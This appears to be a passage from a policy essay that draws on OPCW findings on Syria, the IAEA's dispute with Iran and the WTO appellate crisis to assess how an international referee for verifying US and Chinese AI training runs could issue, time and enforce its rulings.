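The JIM is only one case, and Russia was defending an ally, not itself. Researchers could look for others in which a powerful state helped design a body, kept the ability to disable it, and then lost an important ruling. The World Trade Organization's dispute system provides a long series of them. The United States helped create the system, won and lost many cases there, and complied with most of the rulings against it. But it came to believe that the system's appeals judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body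 could no longer hear cases.

That record suggests that consent can sustain compliance for years when each loss is bearable. To separate the effect of consent from the effect of how much a state loses, researchers would have to compare similarly important losses before bodies that the losing states controlled to different degrees. If states with more control complied more often even when the losses were serious, that would support the claim. If compliance fell at about the same level of loss whoever controlled the body, consent would matter mainly for getting the process started.

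The United States and China could produce more direct evidence with a small agreement, for example on reporting training runs well below the frontier. They would need a jointly appointed referee, real but limited penalties, and enough disputes for each side to lose some. Observers could then see whether a government that lost a dispute accepted the penalty and kept the referee or tried to change the rules.

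## What a rejected finding still does

Assad's government never admitted the chemical attacks, and Iran still denies that it hid nuclear material. Other states acted on the OPCW and IAEA findings anyway, although Russia and China could shield both governments in the Security Council. Inspectors eventually gained far more access in Syria, but they now have much less in Iran.

### How Syria lost and regained its vote

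The OPCW first punished Syria over attacks before the one at Douma. In April 2020 the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored those weapons, declare any others it still had, and settle the open questions about its original declaration. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria did none of this.

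In April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties suspended several of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Syria, Russia, China and Iran voted against. The OPCW had never imposed such a penalty on a member before.

Syria could recover its rights by completing the measures from 2020, but Assad's government completed none of them in the three and a half years before it fell on 8 December 2024. The penalty did little harm to the government, since it had been losing the important votes anyway and Russia could still argue its case in The Hague.

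The new authorities started cooperating within months. In October 2025 the Council welcomed the change after "more than 11 years of obstruction" (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025). In January 2026 the IIT published its fifth report, about a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. It was the team's first investigation with any Syrian cooperation.

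According to the OPCW (2026), the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter took off from Hama airbase and dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder on a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. The Tiger Forces, the unit the team had also blamed for Douma, controlled the flight. The gas injured 35 people the team could name and affected dozens more. The team had 53 witness statements, data on 13 samples, documents from the new government and full access to the country. It could also examine the remains of the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept on its own premises since April 2017, whereas the Douma cylinders had stayed in Syrian custody and disappeared. The team considered the old government's account and found no concrete information to support it.

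Other inspectors were checking what Assad had left out of his declaration. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 suspected sites, at least four of which Syria may have been obliged to declare. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in samples the inspectors took from buried, decaying barrels. In May the inspectors also found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

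On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) reports that Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, credits Qatari diplomacy with building the consensus. Syria had not met the original conditions. Director-General Arias had reported in May that it still hadn't completed any of the 2020 measures. But in November 2025 the Conference had let the Council decide on the basis of "any progress made", and the OPCW justified the decision by citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to the German broadcaster DW.

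### Confirmed findings or new interests

Access proved the inspectors right, but only about the declaration. The undeclared bombs and rockets bear out doubts that the OPCW had held for more than a decade.

The case is weaker for the attacks. In the Kafr Zeita report, the IIT reached the same kind of conclusion with access as it had without, which is some reason to trust its methods. But the report concerns a different attack and doesn't answer the German toxicologists' opinion on the Douma deaths.

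The new government also had its own reasons to cooperate. Its president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, led the offensive that overthrew Assad, so he loses nothing when investigators blame Assad's air force. He also wants to restore Syria's ties with the West. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the United States announced one day before the OPCW's decision that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

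These interests explain why Damascus opened the sites, but not why the sites contained chemical munitions. They matter more for the archive documents, because a government can choose which ones to hand over. Those documents therefore deserve more caution than a sample that OPCW staff collected and several laboratories analysed.

Syria's acceptance of the findings is a discouraging precedent for AI because it came from a new government that had fought a war against the old one. The old government, which had been found responsible, never accepted them.

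### Russia kept its position

Russia continued to reject the findings after its ally Assad fell. In April 2026 its national Security Council, which advises the president, accused the OPCW's mission in Syria of political bias, according to TASS's *Russian Security Council highlights political bias of OPCW technical mission in Syria*. Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN has complained of "new accusations without solid evidence". Jusoor's *Russia Sabotages Chemical Weapons Inspections in Syria* says Russia has regularly cast doubt on the OPCW's monthly reports since Assad's fall.

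The consensus of July 2026 is not evidence of Russia's view, because Russia was not on the Council. It lost its seat in 2023 and tried to return in November 2025. Slovenia and Slovakia won the two seats with 122 and 107 votes, while Russia got 51, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. The OPCW listed Russia as an observer at the Council's March 2026 session.

Many governments probably voted against Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine rather than Syria. Still, in a body without vetoes, other states could shut out a permanent member of the Security Council and then decide without it. The United States and China know this, which may make them reluctant to submit their most valuable technology to such a body.

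### Iran after the vote

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran announced the same day that it would open another uranium enrichment plant. Israel attacked the next day and bombed Iranian nuclear sites until 24 June. The United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

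Grossi, the agency's Director General, spent the summer trying to get inspectors back. According to the IAEA, Iran proposed to consider inspections of undamaged sites case by case, and to negotiate access to damaged sites only after reporting on them. On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities and material. Iran also promised to submit its overdue report on the bombed sites and the uranium in them.

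UN sanctions returned 19 days later. Britain, France and Germany had triggered them under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but under this procedure they could veto only an extension of the relief. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* notes that the three governments cited breaches of the nuclear deal. The sanctions were therefore not a direct penalty for the Board's finding about undeclared sites.

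On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, which asked for information on Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the resolution prompted the cancellation, although Iran had already threatened to suspend the agreement when the sanctions returned. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the agency again stopped its inspections.

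The Board waited almost fifteen months before it reported the breach to the Security Council. In a joint statement published by the UK government, the United States and its three European partners listed five meetings at which the Board had put off the report to give Iran more time. They said this patience "has not led to improved cooperation". On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report the breach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. IntelliNews adds that Grossi was to send the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report to New York.

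The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) misdates the finding in its account of this vote. It says that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026, after Iran had refused access to the bombed sites. The Board made that finding on 12 June 2025, before the bombing, and it concerned years of unanswered questions about undeclared sites. The June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only recalls the earlier finding. The error matters because it makes the finding look like a response to Iran's conduct after the bombing.

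The Security Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto new measures. After the Board's 2006 report, by contrast, the Council demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in late September 2026 that his country would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

By November Iran had hardened its terms, telling the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also promised to resume full safeguards "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". Inspectors were due to visit Iran's newest declared enrichment plant on the day Israel attacked, and the agency still doesn't know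 exactly where at Isfahan the plant is.

### Whether the finding prepared the attack

Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of helping to justify an attack as well as of writing an unfair report. A week into the June 2025 war, Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, called the Board's resolution a final pretext for Israel's attack. Grossi replied in interviews that going to war is a political decision, and that his report could hardly be a basis for it because the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. On the first day of the war, he had told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

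The resolution cannot have prompted the attack. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, and no air force could plan such a campaign overnight. But the resolution may have affected the timing or made the attack easier to defend in public. Grossi's reply accurately describes what he reported, but an inspectorate cannot control how governments use its work.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, has since turned the complaint into a legal argument. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued to the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He cited two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that excuse a state when events make an obligation impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also pointed out that the agency had stopped inspecting first.

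This is a reasonable defence for keeping inspectors out of a plant while it is being bombed, but a weaker one for the months between attacks. It also does not explain why Iran has never sent the written report on its uranium, which would require no visit. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments told the Board in November 2026 that there was "no current technical reason" for keeping inspectors out.

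Iran may have a better reason for secrecy that it cannot state so easily. A report giving the uranium's location would be useful to anyone planning to bomb it. Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect what inspectors learn. A state that fears attack can have grounds for secrecy whether or not it is cheating.

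### Losing track of the uranium

Inspectors measure a country's nuclear material once, seal it or put a camera on it, and on later visits check that the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, rather than measuring all of it again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it breaks, inspectors can no longer rely on their old measurements and have to start again.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel attacked. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, according to Grossi's report of 4 June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). If enriched further, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs, at roughly 44 kilograms each. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked the stock for 17 months.

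If inspectors return and can find only 400 kilograms, Iran could say that the bombing scattered or buried the other 41, which would be almost enough for a bomb. Perhaps nobody could prove otherwise.

Inspectors can weigh uranium later, but for some equipment they have no earlier count to compare a new one against. In June 2022 Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring devices connected with the 2015 deal, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran was making. The IAEA (2025) reported that this knowledge "will not be possible to restore".

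No war was under way in June 2022, and the Board had criticised Iran that month for failing to explain the uranium at undeclared sites. Together with the end of the Cairo agreement, this suggests that Iran answers unwelcome resolutions by letting inspectors see less. The much larger loss of access since June 2025 has two causes that are hard to separate. Najafi says that blaming Iran for it reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The bombing did end the inspections, but Iran decided not to let inspectors back into the damaged sites.

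He also argues that Iran gets no credit for the cooperation it has offered. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* that, after the June 2026 resolution, he told reporters Iran had given the agency access to "all unaffected facilities". But Grossi's report of that month describes access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant during the period it covers, although thirteen declared facilities had escaped damage in the 2025 war.

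### The same gap in an AI agreement

An AI referee would depend on continuity of knowledge even more than the IAEA does. As long as a state hands over the fingerprints of its checkpoints, other states have a record they can test. If the state stops for a month after losing a ruling and then starts again from a new checkpoint, nobody outside knows what its chips did during that month.

The month that the IAEA allows itself for highly enriched uranium would be far too long. In the worked example of a 100-day run, the data centre performs 10^26 operations, or 10^24 a day, so one unrecorded day would be enough for a training run at the 2025 draft treaty's ceiling for most runs. Over 17 months, it could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations.

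A finished computation also leaves no physical material to weigh. If the state had kept its own records, it could hand them over later and let a verifier replay parts of them. The replays would show that somebody had done the computation, but not that these chips had done it during the gap, because the state could have produced the records afterwards or on other machines.

Fear of attack would make such gaps more likely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members bomb data centres in some circumstances, and the records a verifier needs would also help an attacker choose targets. A government that lost a ruling might stop reporting because it was cheating or because it expected an attack, and other governments would struggle to tell which.

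### How undecided governments voted

Rejected findings can still influence countries that have no fixed side. The votes on Syria and Iran are a rough measure of this.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW decision to name those responsible in Syria, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| OPCW suspension of Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 |
| IAEA finding of non-compliance by Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
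| IAEA demand for information and access, June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| IAEA report of Iran to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Opposition at the OPCW fell from 24 votes to 15 after the IIT's first report, even though the second decision imposed a penalty. An increase in abstentions accounts for most of the drop, so some governments apparently stopped defending Syria but didn't want to punish it. On Iran, support grew slowly while Russia and China stayed opposed.

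These numbers are only suggestive. The questions differed from vote to vote, not every OPCW member took part, and the IAEA Board's membership rotates. By 2026 Iran had also kept inspectors out of its bombed sites for a year, which may have persuaded more governments than the old uranium particles did. A vote to condemn also requires little of a government, which may go on trading with the state it condemned.

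### When the loser holds a veto

The United States and China can each veto Security Council measures, and both are far more important trading partners than Syria or Iran. Other states would need ways to act outside the Council.

After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, governments showed that they can act against a permanent member of the UN Security Council. More than twenty of them expelled over a hundred Russian diplomats that March, relying on Britain's account and their trust in an ally. The OPCW confirmed which poison had been used about two weeks later, too late to affect their decision, although the finding may have helped them defend it. Allies of the United States or China might similarly choose a side before an AI referee had calculated anything.

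The mechanism that restored UN sanctions on Iran is a more promising model, because it was designed so that a veto could not stop it. An AI agreement could have a similar clause. If the referee ruled that a state had made a false claim about a training run, and arbitrators found that this breached the agreement, the consequences would begin after a fixed period unless both rivals agreed to stop them.

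Other states would have to be able to impose the consequences without the loser's help. They could stop selling it chips or chipmaking equipment, bar its AI services from government contracts, or refuse to host its data centres. The accusing state could also be released from its own limits on training. That would probably worry the loser more than anything third countries did, but it might restart the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. It would also give an accuser that secretly wanted to leave the agreement an incentive to bring cases.

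Iran's experience also shows the limits of automatic penalties. Russia and China refuse to recognise the restored UN resolutions, so the resolutions' effect depends on which governments enforce them, and Iran reacted by threatening the Cairo agreement. A clause for AI would also need to penalise states for withholding information. For example, if a state stopped handing over fingerprints, the penalties could begin within days without a new ruling.

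### How soon a ruling would have to come

The existing inspectorates are slow. The IIT named those responsible for the Douma attack almost five years later, and those responsible for the Kafr Zeita attack more than nine years later. The OPCW suspended Syria four years after the Ltamenah attacks. The IAEA found Iran non-compliant six years after it first asked about the country's undeclared sites.

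An AI ruling would lose much of its value once the training run ended. A trillion-weight model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The state could agree to delete the model but keep a copy in a safe, and no inspector could prove that no copy remained.

In the worked example, step 600,000 falls on about day 57 of the 100-day run. If a verifier replayed that step at once and found a mismatch, the reruns for a dispute would take about five days. If the states then took twelve days to vote, as the IAEA Board did in June 2025, they would finish around day 74, with 26 days of training left. Two weeks of argument over access, then two weeks of appeals, would use up the rest.

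This timetable is possible only if the state hands over fingerprints throughout the run and the verifier checks them as they arrive. If the checks happen only at the end, the referee can still establish what happened, but the state will already have its model.

A late ruling would still have some use. Copying a model is easy, but running it for millions of users or thousands of automated researchers takes many chips, so other states could still limit the loser's use of the model by restricting that country's supply of new ones. This would work slowly and would have much less effect on a country that makes its own chips.

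### What would show whether other states would act

Researchers could start by checking which governments changed export licences, banking rules or contracts after the suspension of Syria in 2021 and the finding against Iran in 2025, and whether those governments had been undecided beforehand. For Iran, the period between 12 June and 28 September 2025 is especially useful because the finding was in force but the UN sanctions had not yet returned, though the war would complicate the comparison. If almost no government outside the accusers' alliances changed anything, a rejected finding would appear to have much less influence than the votes suggest.

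An experiment could test whether an exact ruling makes other countries more willing to act. Officials from countries close to neither rival could take part in an exercise about a disputed training run. Some would get a calculation they could repeat, and others only an intelligence briefing from the accuser. The organisers would compare how many in each group agreed to a specific and costly measure, such as cancelling a chip order.

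The best evidence would come from asking governments to commit before any dispute. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all make chips or equipment that an AI power would find hard to replace. If they passed laws requiring them to stop sales to either rival within, say, two weeks of a ruling against it, the ruling would have force even if the loser called it a fraud. If they refused, or would agree only to penalties against China, negotiators would know before signing that a rejected ruling could do little to the United States.
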